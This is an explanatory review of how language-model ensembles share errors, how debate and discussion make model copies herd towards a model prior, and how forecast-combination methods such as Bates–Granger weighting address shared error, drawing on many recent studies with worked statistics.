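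Different models also share much of their error. Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, so thirty such answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were hardly more alike than models from different families. Every model guessed too high on average, so combining models did not reduce the overall bias.

The researchers checked the answer key by picking out the 29 questions on which the models agreed with one another but differed from the key by a factor of more than thirty. The correct value could be looked up for four of these, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 questions reduced the models' typical shared error by only about 5 per cent.

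### What thirty copies add

Using a team of thirty copies of a model instead of one reduced the average error by 1.7 per cent for the median model and by at most 5.4 per cent. For a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the team was no better than one copy. If each model's answers had been just as far from the truth but unbiased on every question, thirty copies would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 per cent.

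The gain from averaging is small because the copies usually err on the same side. If thirty answers are all too high, their errors don't cancel, and the error of their average equals their average error. Measured by squared error, averaging helps slightly more, since it can remove at most the 9 per cent of the variance that the copies do not share. Removing all of it would lower the typical error by about 5 per cent. By this measure, the average of thirty copies is about as accurate as that of 1.10 independent ones.

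On 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, teams of thirty reduced their error by 1.0 per cent. A third set had 15 questions about the number of objects in a container. The median reduction was 2.1 per cent, but one model, gpt-oss-20b, reduced its error by 21.7 per cent. Its answers to the same question varied a lot, with an error correlation of only 0.19, so averaging could cancel some of the error. This agrees with the theory, but 15 questions are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

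The study included no leading commercial models, and it ran every model with extended reasoning switched off and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Models that reason at length might share fewer errors or give more varied answers, but the study did not test this.

### Debate compared with a second look

The teams of copies then debated, with two rounds of revision after the first answers. In teams of five, the middle half of the answers at first spanned a factor of about 1.6, and after the last round a factor of 1.03. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave exactly the same number on half or more of the questions. (Five of the models had been that uniform before any contact.)

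The error that the copies shared had a standard deviation of 2.64 orders of magnitude both before and after debate. A single copy had an average error of 2.281. Averaging five copies reduced the error to 2.251, and debate reduced it further to 2.233. This was a total improvement of 2.1 per cent over a single copy, and it took fifteen times as many model calls. Debate clearly improved the team's answer for eight models and worsened it for four.

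Even this small gain may not be due to the teammates, because each copy also had two more attempts at the question. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran a second version in which each copy saw only its own previous answer. Error fell by 0.029 orders of magnitude without teammates and by 0.021 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But the spread of answers shrank from 0.22 to 0.05 with teammates and grew to 0.43 without them. Contact with teammates made the copies agree, while the extra attempts account for the improvement.

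The copies converged even though they were told that consensus was not the goal and that they should keep their estimates unless they found a concrete mistake in their own work. This herding did little harm to the average, but it made the spread of the final estimates useless as a measure of uncertainty.

The software used for the debates misread some numbers in scientific notation, so in 22.5 per cent of the same-model teams, at least one copy saw a wrong version of a teammate's answer. Leaving those teams out did not change the results above. The fault also affected 32.6 per cent of the teams that mixed different models. Across all mixed teams, debate seemed to increase error by 0.088 orders of magnitude, but the increase was only 0.012 without the affected teams, so the researchers draw no conclusion about mixed teams. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026),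 describes a forecasting study in which discussion made mixed groups more accurate but did not help groups of one model.

### Mixing models without debate

Fortuna and Bertalanič also combined first answers from different models, in all 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five models. The error of a typical mixture was 6.3 per cent smaller than the average error of its members' own teams, about four times the gain from adding copies of the same model.

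A user could do better still by picking the best model. Mixing the five models closest in accuracy gave a gain of 6.6 per cent, but the mixture was not reliably better than a team made up only of the best of those five. No mixture was significantly better than a team of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model.

Among mixtures of five models, the mixture's error had a correlation of 0.98 with its members' average error and of −0.10 with the average correlation between their errors. The members' accuracy mattered far more than how much their errors differed, partly because their accuracy varied so much, with average errors from 1.7 to 2.9 orders of magnitude. Differences between errors should matter more when the members are about equally accurate.

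### Three models on 568 forecasting questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is the source of the best-known figure for shared error in forecasts. Spiro put 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked each model for a single probability per question, without search or reasoning. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome.

| | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | Metaculus community |
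|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Average error | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 | not reported |

All three models gave "yes" too high a probability on average. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise" and that consulting all three is hardly better than consulting one. By the formula for the effective number, three forecasters with this mean correlation are worth 1.2 independent forecasters.

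The events took place between 2019 and 2025 and the models answered in 2025, so some models' training text probably included the outcomes. Spiro dropped the 27 per cent of questions that all three models answered confidently and correctly, and the average correlation stayed at 0.78. This filter also removes questions that were simply easy. The figure has a larger problem than leaked answers.

### The part of the error that belongs to the event

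Suppose two people forecast the toss of a fair coin. One gives heads a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.42. If the coin lands heads, their errors are −0.45 and −0.58, and if it lands tails, they are +0.55 and +0.42. Measured against the outcome, both errors are large and always have the same sign. Measured against the true probability of 0.5, the errors are only +0.05 and −0.08, and they are unrelated.

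Write q for the true chance of an event given everything the forecasters could have known, p_i for the forecast of member i, and y for the outcome. Then

p_i − y = (p_i − q) + (q − y)

The first bracket is the forecaster's own mistake. The second is the same for everyone and has a variance of q(1 − q). If the forecasters' own mistakes are independent and average zero, with variance v, the correlation between two members' errors is

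ρ = q(1 − q) / [q(1 − q) + v]

If the true chance is 0.5 and the mistakes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or about 0.96. The table gives the correlation for other cases, all with independent mistakes.

| True chance | Mistakes of 0.05 | Mistakes of 0.1 | Mistakes of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

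With a correlation of 0.96, the effective number of forecasters can never exceed 1.04. Yet the average of a hundred such forecasters would typically miss the true chance by only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for each of them alone. The effective number correctly reflects the small improvement in the Brier score, from 0.26 to 0.25. The improvement is small because most of the score was unavoidable.

The error correlation also rises as forecasters improve. Two perfect forecasters would have an error correlation of 1, so a high correlation can reflect skill as well as shared bias. Fermi questions don't have this problem because each has a fixed answer, and only a mistake in the answer key could raise the correlation in the same way.

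### What remains of the 0.77

Spiro's table allows a rough correction. The variance of a model's errors is its Brier score minus the square of its average error, which gives 0.169 for GPT-4o, 0.156 for Claude and 0.162 for Gemini. Multiplying each pair's correlation by the two models' standard deviations gives covariances of 0.134, 0.124 and 0.118. The outcomes contribute the same amount to every variance and covariance, so subtracting that amount leaves the part due to the models' own mistakes.

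The community's Brier score of 0.084 can be used to estimate that amount. Subtracting it throughout gives correlations of about 0.63, 0.49 and 0.45, which average about 0.5. Three models would then be worth about 1.5 independent ones.

The figure of 0.5 is only a rough indication. The community made mistakes of its own, so 0.084 is probably too much to subtract, and subtracting 0.05 instead would give a correlation of 0.67. But the community may also have had news that the models lacked. In that case, more of the models' common error was unavoidable given the information they had, and the correlation in how they used that information could be below 0.5. Leaked outcomes also break the assumption that a model's mistakes are unrelated to how the event turned out.

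So the models' own mistakes probably do correlate substantially, but the raw figure understates the gain from consulting all three. Spiro's numbers imply that the average of the three forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.150. Individually, the models scored 0.175 on average, and Claude, the best of them, scored 0.161.

Spiro also compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research. Those human figures are very unlikely to refer to the same kinds of questions and errors. If outcomes contribute 0.084 and people's mistakes are independent, a correlation of 0.3 would mean a Brier score of about 0.28, which is worse than always answering 50 per cent.

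### Measures that leave the outcome out

Subtracting one member's error from another's cancels the outcome, since (p_i − y) − (p_j − y) = p_i − p_j, so the spread of the forecasts contains no outcome noise. By the diversity identity, this spread equals the improvement in Brier score of the average forecast over the members' average score. Users can therefore work out how much averaging helped on a study's questions if it reports the members' scores and the spread of their forecasts, but not if it reports only an error correlation.

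Measuring how much of the models' own error is shared requires an estimate of the true chance of each event. The price on a prediction market, where people bet on events, is a reasonable estimate if it dates from the same moment as the forecasts. A later price is unsuitable because prices move towards 0 or 1 as the outcome becomes known, so the measure would again partly reflect the outcome.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic, 2026) compared five models' forecasts with one another on 113 Metaculus questions. Forecasts from GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to those from Gemini 3 Pro, while those from Grok 4 and a version of gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting differed more. Good forecasters also agree when they are all close to the truth, so agreement does not necessarily mean shared error. The team therefore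 looked at accuracy as well.

Of the 101 possible ways to draw five forecasts from the models, with at most three from any one, the best used two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, leaving out Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points, even though Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points.

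These differences are small, and the researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, which favours combinations that were lucky. The models also worked from research collected in advance, which may have made their forecasts more alike.

### When the average is worse than no opinion

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about events on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none could search the web. The main test used 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after every model's training data ended.

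| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 forecasts | 0.343 |
| Mean of the 15 forecasts | 0.313 |
| Neural network trained on older questions | 0.264 |
| Always answering 50 per cent | 0.250 |
| Weighted combination trained on older questions | 0.241 |

The mean did worse than always answering 50 per cent would have, and it was on the right side of 50 per cent only 51 per cent of the time. If the models' errors had been unrelated, their average would have stayed near 50 per cent and scored about 0.25. The mean's actual score was higher, which means that the models often leaned the same way without good reason.

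The two trained methods learned from 160 older questions. The weighted combination is a logistic regression, which multiplies each model's forecast by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights, but a model's accuracy had almost no effect on its weight. Douven concludes that the trained methods exploit differences between the models' errors.

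Caution also helps them a good deal. An automated search for a simple formula that imitates the neural network found one that uses only the difference between the forecasts of Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku. If Gemini's forecast is 0.9 and Haiku's is 0.6, the formula gives 0.57, and its result always stays between 0.27 and 0.73. It scored 0.243.

Ignoring the models altogether would have achieved 0.063 of the improvement from 0.313 to 0.241, and only the remaining 0.009 required using them. The trained methods did pick up some information. Given one statement that turned out true and one that turned out false, the neural network rated the true one higher about 66 per cent of the time, while the plain mean did no better than chance. But with 94 questions, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

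Douven's results also show how much leaked outcomes can distort such comparisons. On 208 questions that included older ones, the average of the five small models had a Brier score 36 per cent higher than that of the ten larger models. On the 94 newer questions, the gap was 9 per cent. The combining methods were also trained on some of the older questions. Douven regards this as a handicap because the models' errors followed a different pattern on those questions.

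### Three models that nearly always say Buy

*Unanimously Bullish* reports an extreme case of agreement in daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks between February and November 2026. A call counts as right if the price moves in the predicted direction over about a month. When all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day, they all said Buy 97.0 per cent of the time in calm markets and 95.6 per cent after the market had fallen.

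The models tended to be right or wrong together, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs, so three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9 per cent of the time, while the majority of three independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9 per cent of the time.

The correlation is high mainly because all three models were judged against the same stock outcomes. If two coins weighted to come up Buy 98 per cent of the time were tossed for stocks of which 60 per cent rise, their errors would have a correlation of 0.92, even though the tosses are independent of the stocks and of each other. Cohen's kappa for the calls themselves is more informative, as it allows for how often each model's call is Buy. It was 0.64, which still indicates substantial agreement.

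For the same reason, it may be impossible for any panel to reach 64.9 per cent accuracy. If public information allows an accuracy of only 60 per cent, models that all use it well will be right and wrong about the same stocks. To do better as a group, they would need different information from one another about each stock.

The figures also leave out some of the disagreement. They cover only the 189 cases in which all three models said Buy or Sell, although DeepSeek made 746 calls and Claude made 1,109. This excludes every case in which a model answered Hold, the mildest way to disagree with a Buy. DeepSeek said Sell in 27.5 per cent of all its calls and Claude in 1.8 per cent, so the models differ more than the 189 cases suggest.

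### AI ensembles and human crowds in late 2026

Forecasts from AI systems can share many errors and still be as accurate as those of a human crowd. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions from a live tournament. As Douven recounts, they could not distinguish its accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters. With so few questions, they could have detected only a large difference.

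Douven found a much wider gap when comparing the models with market prices. On the 208 questions, the average of the 15 models had a Brier score of 0.266, while the market price from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132. Douven suggests that a market is harder to beat than a one-off survey because traders with special knowledge keep betting and reacting to one another. The models also had to rely on memory, and some had training data that ended years before the others'.

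Current forecasting systems, which search for news, do far better. Wilson reports how teams of leading bots scored against teams of professional forecasters on Metaculus. A negative score means the professionals were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
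| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The questions differ from season to season, so small changes mean little, but the improvement between mid-2025 and 2026 is large. The best individual human forecasters are still ahead of the bots, and in the summer of 2026 four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, support the same conclusion. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in the spring contest, which had 1,130 human entrants. Only 54 of those people answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot would also have ranked 33rd among them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first, as of 20 August, when the contest was still running. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems.

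Human crowds could also start to share the models' errors by consulting the models. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards those the models later produced, but no more than one would expect if both were approaching the truth. The test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated.

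Spiro also averaged the errors within each of five topics, such as health and technology. For questions from before ChatGPT, the human averages correlated at 0.87 with the models' averages, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models learned human biases. But these averages also depend on how the events turned out. The human average for technology comes from 16 questions, and if several unlikely events failed to happen, both people and models would appear too optimistic about technology.

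The Forecasting Research Institute's claim that AI systems now match superforecasters has also drawn criticism. On part of its ForecastBench test, forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had scored worse than the price they were given. After correcting for the number of comparisons, none had reliably beaten it, though the AI system Cassi and the median of the superforecasters came closest. On these questions, someone who copied the price would have done about as well as the best people and AI systems. Showing every forecaster the same price also gives them all the same starting point, so averaging their forecasts cannot remove any error in the price.

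## Whether language models update in this way

Language models weren't designed to average one another's opinions, so researchers have tested whether they do. They let several copies of a model discuss a topic, turn each message into a number, and look for the equation that best predicts the next round. Disagreement usually shrinks, as it would if the models were averaging. But many groups settle on an opinion that depends more on the model than on the members' initial opinions.

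### Thirty agents on a random network

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) put thirty copies of one model on a randomly generated social network. They gave the copies opinions on climate change, vaccines or gun control that ranged from complete opposition to strong belief. The copies took turns writing posts, and each read up to ten of its neighbours' earlier posts before writing. A separate program scored every post by comparing its meaning with that of two reference texts, one for the position and one against it. The researchers ran the experiment with small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

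For each pairing of model and topic, the researchers fitted eight equations to 24 discussions and tested the predictions on eight more. One equation was DeGroot's weighted averaging. Others added each copy's own conviction, extra weight on like-minded neighbours, or a constant pull towards a single opinion shared by all the copies. This shared opinion is the model prior, and the copies drift towards it wherever they start.

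Only the pull improved the predictions much. It cut the cumulative error in the predicted group mean by 88 per cent for Llama on vaccines, but by only about 14 per cent for Gemma on climate change. For several pairings, the best predictions came from an equation in which the copies have no contact with one another and each drifts from its assigned opinion to the prior. Copies that all drift to the same point will end up agreeing even if none of them influences another, so growing agreement in a discussion does not prove that the members are averaging.

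Probine and colleagues warn that the pull may partly reflect the prompts or the way they measured opinions. The scoring program agreed only moderately with human readers and was less reliable on posts that expressed doubt about human-caused climate change. Until a copy wrote its first post, the program scored the sentence that assigned the copy its opinion. If such sentences tend to get different scores from posts, the change in score at the first post would also look like a pull.

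These scores also have no correct values, so the fits can show how opinions move but not whether they become more accurate. The gun control dispute has no agreed answer, and although the science on climate and vaccines is clear, it does not determine a correct score on a scale of expressed agreement.

### Where the pull leads

The equation with conviction and a pull can be written as

x_i(t+1) = λ_self x_i(t) + λ_others × (average of the opinions i hears) + λ0 x_i(0) + λb b

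where b is the model prior and the four weights add up to 1. Here λ_others measures social influence and λ0 measures own conviction.

Suppose the weights are balanced, so that every member receives as much weight from others as it gives. Averaging the equation over all members then gives

m(t+1) = (1 − λ0 − λb) m(t) + λ0 m0 + λb b

where m0 is the mean of the first opinions. The mean stops changing when m(t+1) equals m(t), which happens at

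m = (λ0 m0 + λb b) / (λ0 + λb)

Neither the number of members nor λ_others appears in this formula. The table shows what happens when the model prior is 140 and three members start at 80, 100 and 120 and always hear the average of the whole group.

| Weight on own current opinion | Weight on group average | Weight on own first opinion | Weight on model prior | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
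| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 98, 100, 102 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 130, 132, 134 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 131, 132, 133 |
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 131, 132, 133 |

The mean stays at 100 without a pull, as in the simple model of influence and conviction, and moves to 132 with one. If the members listen more to the group, they end up closer together, but their mean is still 132. Halving both the pull and the conviction, as in the last row, only makes the group take longer to reach that mean.

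Adding members hardly helps either. Suppose the truth is 100 and the first opinions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 30. The average of the first opinions then has an expected squared error of 100 with nine members and 1 with 900. After a long discussion with the weights in the second row, the expected squared error is 1,028 with nine members and 1,024 with 900. A larger group has a more accurate m0, but m0 counts for only a fifth of the final answer.

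If members have no conviction, even a very weak pull towards the prior eventually brings the group to it. When members give the prior 1 per cent of their weight in each round, the group needs about 69 rounds to cover half the distance, so the pull would hardly matter in a debate of two or three rounds.

The assumption of balanced weights affects only the relative weight of the first opinions. In any network, the prior's share of every member's final opinion is λb/(λ0 + λb), because everyone a member hears is subject to the same pull toward the prior. A hub, or agents with narrow attention, can change only how the remaining share is divided among the first opinions.

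In the fits by Probine and colleagues, the prior's share is between 88 and 100 per cent. For Llama on gun control it is 88 per cent, so two groups whose average scores started one point apart would finish 0.12 points apart. The fitted weights imply that a group moves halfway to its eventual average score in about 1.4 to 3.6 time steps, and the discussions lasted about ten steps.

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. Their agents usually reached consensus, at a speed closely related to the network's structure. But the opinion they agreed on differed from the one DeGroot's model predicts, and depended heavily on the topic and the model's biases and hardly at all on the starting opinions.

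### When the pull helps

A pull towards the prior makes the group more accurate if the truth is closer to the new mean than to the mean of the first opinions. In the example, the mean moves from 100 to 132, so the pull helps if the truth is above 116 and hurts if it is below. If the truth is 140, the error falls from 40 to 8.

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) gives some idea of where priors lie. Brockers and colleagues had pairs of agents discuss twelve statements, from "The earth is flat" to "Pizza is better than sushi", and after each exchange asked both agents how far they agreed with the statement. They also asked each model for its opinion without assigning it one. Pairs often moved towards an opinion close to this default, which is good evidence that the pull towards it is not merely a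 by-product of scoring text.

On questions with a scientific consensus, such as whether vaccinations are necessary for public health, the pull was towards the consensus. It would therefore correct a group whose members had started with false opinions. But the prior depends on the model's training. When Brockers and colleagues trained one model further on Telegram messages that denied the importance of climate change, its agents drifted towards denial.

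Some models also tended to agree with whatever statement they were asked about, even when the researchers reversed its meaning. For Llama, this tendency was about as strong as the pull towards the default opinion. A group of such agents could reach opposite conclusions depending on the wording of the question.

Two results suggest that the formula exaggerates the pull in some settings. GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the most capable of the six models, changed their opinions least, and for them contact tended to matter more than the prior. The pull and the influence of the other agent both weakened after the first exchanges. If the weights on the first opinion and the prior both halve after every round, the mean in the example stops at about 113.5 instead of 132.

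Panels of AI judges and forecasters normally start without assigned opinions. If a panel's members are copies of one model, their first answers are already close to the model's prior, so discussion changes little, and they share any error in that prior from the start. The pull toward the prior matters more when a developer assigns different viewpoints to make a panel diverse, because discussion can undo that diversity.

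### Close fits and poor ones

Models are more likely to average their opinions on a topic where they have no settled view. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five copies of a model, "What kind of person is Noah?", without saying who Noah was. Each copy started with a different attitude, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the discussion lasted twenty rounds. A program scored how positive each message was.

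Plain averaging described DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly and Qwen2.5 fairly well. It described Mistral Large worst, with more than a hundred times as much unexplained error as for DeepSeek. In a second condition, the prompts also kept each agent's first message, and the researchers fitted a version of averaging anchored to the agent's first opinion. The models ranked in the same order for fit, and agents gave their first opinions between 2 and 18 per cent of the weight. Brockers and colleagues also found large differences between models, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

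These fits are weaker evidence for averaging than they look. After the first round, the prompt told agents to combine others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to an instruction to average. The researchers fitted twenty free weights to 95 opinion scores and did not test the fit on new discussions. The unexplained error can also be small because opinions had stopped changing, and when that happens, an equation that predicts no change is nearly always right.

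The estimated weights were also unstable. In a discussion between the five different models, fitting plain averaging produced an estimated weight of 76 per cent on Qwen's answers for DeepSeek, and zero on its own. In the condition with an anchor, the estimates were zero for Qwen's answers and 34 per cent for DeepSeek's own. The prompts differed between the two discussions, but such a large change suggests that one discussion is not enough to establish how much each model influences the others.

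Averaging may describe how models update numerical estimates better than how they update opinions written in prose. In the earlier experiment with a planted hub, weighted averaging explained most of the variation in the numerical estimates of small Qwen models.

### Opinions that leave their starting range

If members update by averaging, no opinion can move outside the range of the initial opinions, whatever the weights. For example, three doctors who initially give a diagnosis probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 cannot reach 0.9 by averaging. Conviction does not change this, because it only pulls a member back to a point inside the range.

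In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) tested the prediction on medical diagnosis. Three copies of a model saw the same symptoms and gave probabilities for their five most likely diseases. They then revised their answers five times, each time after reading one other copy's answer and explanation. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct disease moved more than 0.10 outside its starting range in 77 per cent of discussions, against 23 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 27 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. In one Llama discussion, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

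Chance could produce some of these cases. Each discussion has three first answers and fifteen later ones. If all eighteen were independent draws from one distribution, the highest would be among the later fifteen in 83 per cent of discussions. When Pokharel and Dantu counted departures of just 0.02, all three models left the range about 75 per cent of the time, so small departures mean little. Larger ones are more informative, but a model whose answers vary a lot between draws will also produce more of those.

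An equation is better tested by fitting it to some discussions and checking whether it predicts another on the same case. Pokharel and Dantu added a hidden anchor for each agent, an opinion that continually draws the agent towards it and may lie outside the range of the agents' starting opinions. For Llama, the equation with anchors explained 44 per cent of the variation in how opinions changed, while averaging explained about 5 per cent. For Qwen it did no better than averaging, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. The researchers acknowledge that their positive result rests on one model.

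Leaving the range can be justified. Suppose two doctors consider a disease as likely as not, and then each runs a separate test that justifies a probability of 0.8. If the tests are independent, the combined evidence justifies a probability of about 0.94, which is higher than either doctor's own estimate. But the three copies all saw the same symptoms, so their agreement gave them no reason to become more confident. Their agreement was not a sign of accuracy either, since the group's leading diagnosis was right in 43 per cent of Llama's discussions and in 57 per cent for each of the other models.

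### From beliefs to words and back

Even if agents averaged perfectly, they would still have to express their opinions in words and interpret each other's. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measured how this affects a group. They stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. When an agent spoke, the model turned a verbal description of its belief into a short comment. The same model then read the comment and estimated how strongly it supported each side, and a fixed formula updated the listeners' beliefs.

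Twenty agents discussed whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. They started with an average belief of 0.50 in favour of rail. When agents had almost no conviction, averaging predicted that they would agree on a value near 0.50.

| Model | Belief on which agents agreed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 |

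The formula was exact, so the shift came from writing and reading the opinions. Llama made every opinion seem somewhat more favourable to roads than it was. Claude exaggerated pro-roads opinions, so that a belief of 0.35 came across as 0.24, but conveyed pro-rail opinions fairly accurately. The GPT models exaggerated both sides, and the errors largely cancelled.

Small distortions add up over many rounds. If agents adopt the average of what they read, and every comment comes across as 0.02 less favourable than intended, the mean falls from 0.50 to 0.10 in twenty rounds. If they keep a fifth of their weight on their first opinions, the mean never falls below 0.42. Akbar and colleagues found the same effect in their experiment. For all four models, final beliefs stayed close to the predictions when some agents had strong conviction.

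The distortion is easy to miss because speakers' beliefs and the beliefs readers inferred correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, and a constant bias does not lower a correlation. In experiments where researchers see only the text, the resulting drift would look like a return to the model's prior opinion, even on a fictional topic where it has none.

### Songs that became popular by accident

An experiment needs a group of agents who have no contact with each other to separate herding from agreement that already existed. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 13 models recommended newly written songs. Each agent was given an invented age, background and musical taste. It chose four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without seeing anyone else's choices. The other agents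 were divided into sixteen separate "worlds" of 720, where each agent saw how often earlier agents in the same world had recommended every song. In eight of these worlds, the songs were also listed with the most recommended first.

This design distinguishes two sources of agreement. If copies of a model tend to recommend the same songs independently, those songs will be popular in every world, but if the agents follow one another, different songs will become popular in different worlds. Without contact, randomly chosen halves of the 1,440 agents gave each song nearly the same share of recommendations. The shares differed much more between worlds where agents had contact, and this was true for all 13 models.

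Early choices had a lasting effect. For every model, when popular songs came first, the choices of the first thirty agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among the independent agents did. Each agent responded to the counts from earlier agents, so the process resembled a Pólya urn, in which a share gained through early luck does not shrink on average.

Hashemi and colleagues checked for correction by comparing the first and second halves of each world. In a 2006 experiment where people downloaded unfamiliar songs, later choices moved closer to independent tastes in 15 of 16 worlds. Language models' choices did not move consistently in either direction. The models also departed further from independent judgement than people did, about nine times as far on average when they saw only the counts and four times as far when popular songs came first. These ratios are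 only a rough comparison, because people listened to recordings of different songs and could sample as many as they liked.

Models with higher scores on a general test of ability herded less. When popular songs came first, the rank correlation between ability and departure from independent judgement was −0.85, and GPT-5 was close to the human level. Later models may therefore herd less on simple tasks. Tastes in music, like opinions on gun control, have no correct answer, so the experiment measured how far contact moved the agents but not whether it made them less accurate.

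### A wrong answer with no one behind it

Peer-pressure experiments use questions that have correct answers. They are modelled on a 1951 study by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people heard a group unanimously give a wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the group on about 32 per cent of such trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which tests models by showing them seven peers who all choose the same wrong option.

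Language models also change their answers when a group disagrees with them. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), each model answered alone and then again after learning that several peers unanimously disagreed. When models gave up their own answers, they mostly switched to the one the group had named. Doubt alone would have spread the new answers over several options, so the peers evidently did more than make the models unsure.

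This still does not show that models respond to peers as such. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) compared several versions of the pressure on six small models. After a model answered correctly, it read six lines asserting the same wrong answer and then answered again.

| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
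| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The bare assertion "The answer is B", repeated six times, swayed the models more than the same statement attributed to six people. Most of what looks like conformity in these models is therefore a response to the text. Some of it is instability, since the models changed 25.7 per cent of their correct answers even when six lines with no named speaker all repeated the correct answer.

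Proportionate updating fitted poorly in a smaller test by Hu and Qu, with two of the models. If a model adopted each answer in proportion to its frequency, counting its own answer once, one person with a different answer would change its mind 50 per cent of the time and six people would do so 86 per cent of the time. The actual figures were 51 and 63 per cent. When the assertion had no speaker, repetition made it less effective. A single line changed 92 per cent of answers, and six lines changed 75 per cent.

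Repeated assertion was almost as effective when the assertion was correct. When it was not attributed to a speaker, models corrected 63.1 per cent of their wrong answers. In this respect, the models resemble the agents in the martingale account of debate, which copy answers regardless of whether they are correct.

Hu and Qu also found that models were usually very sure of their new wrong answers, giving them an average probability of 0.92. A confidence score would therefore not reveal which members of a panel had copied. A vote count would not reveal this either, since several agents that read the same web page can all repeat its mistaken claim. When the six lines appeared as a retrieved reference, they overturned 80.4 per cent of correct answers, about as many as the panel of experts did.

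## Which changes reduce the shared error

More copies of one model can cancel private error but not shared error, and more discussion can increase herding. To reduce shared error, a developer can change how a program combines the answers, which systems are on the panel, or what evidence they read. Each change reduces only errors from a particular source, and some make other errors worse.

### Weights from the error covariance

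In 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger asked how to combine two forecasts so that the combined error has the smallest possible variance. Their method, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains, assumes that both forecasts are right on average and that their error variances stay the same over time. Call the variances v₁ and v₂ and the covariance c. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the combined error has variance

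w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂ + 2w(1 − w)c

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

With more members, the best weights give every member's error the same covariance with the combined error. If one member's covariance were lower than the others', moving some weight to that member would reduce the variance of the combined error.

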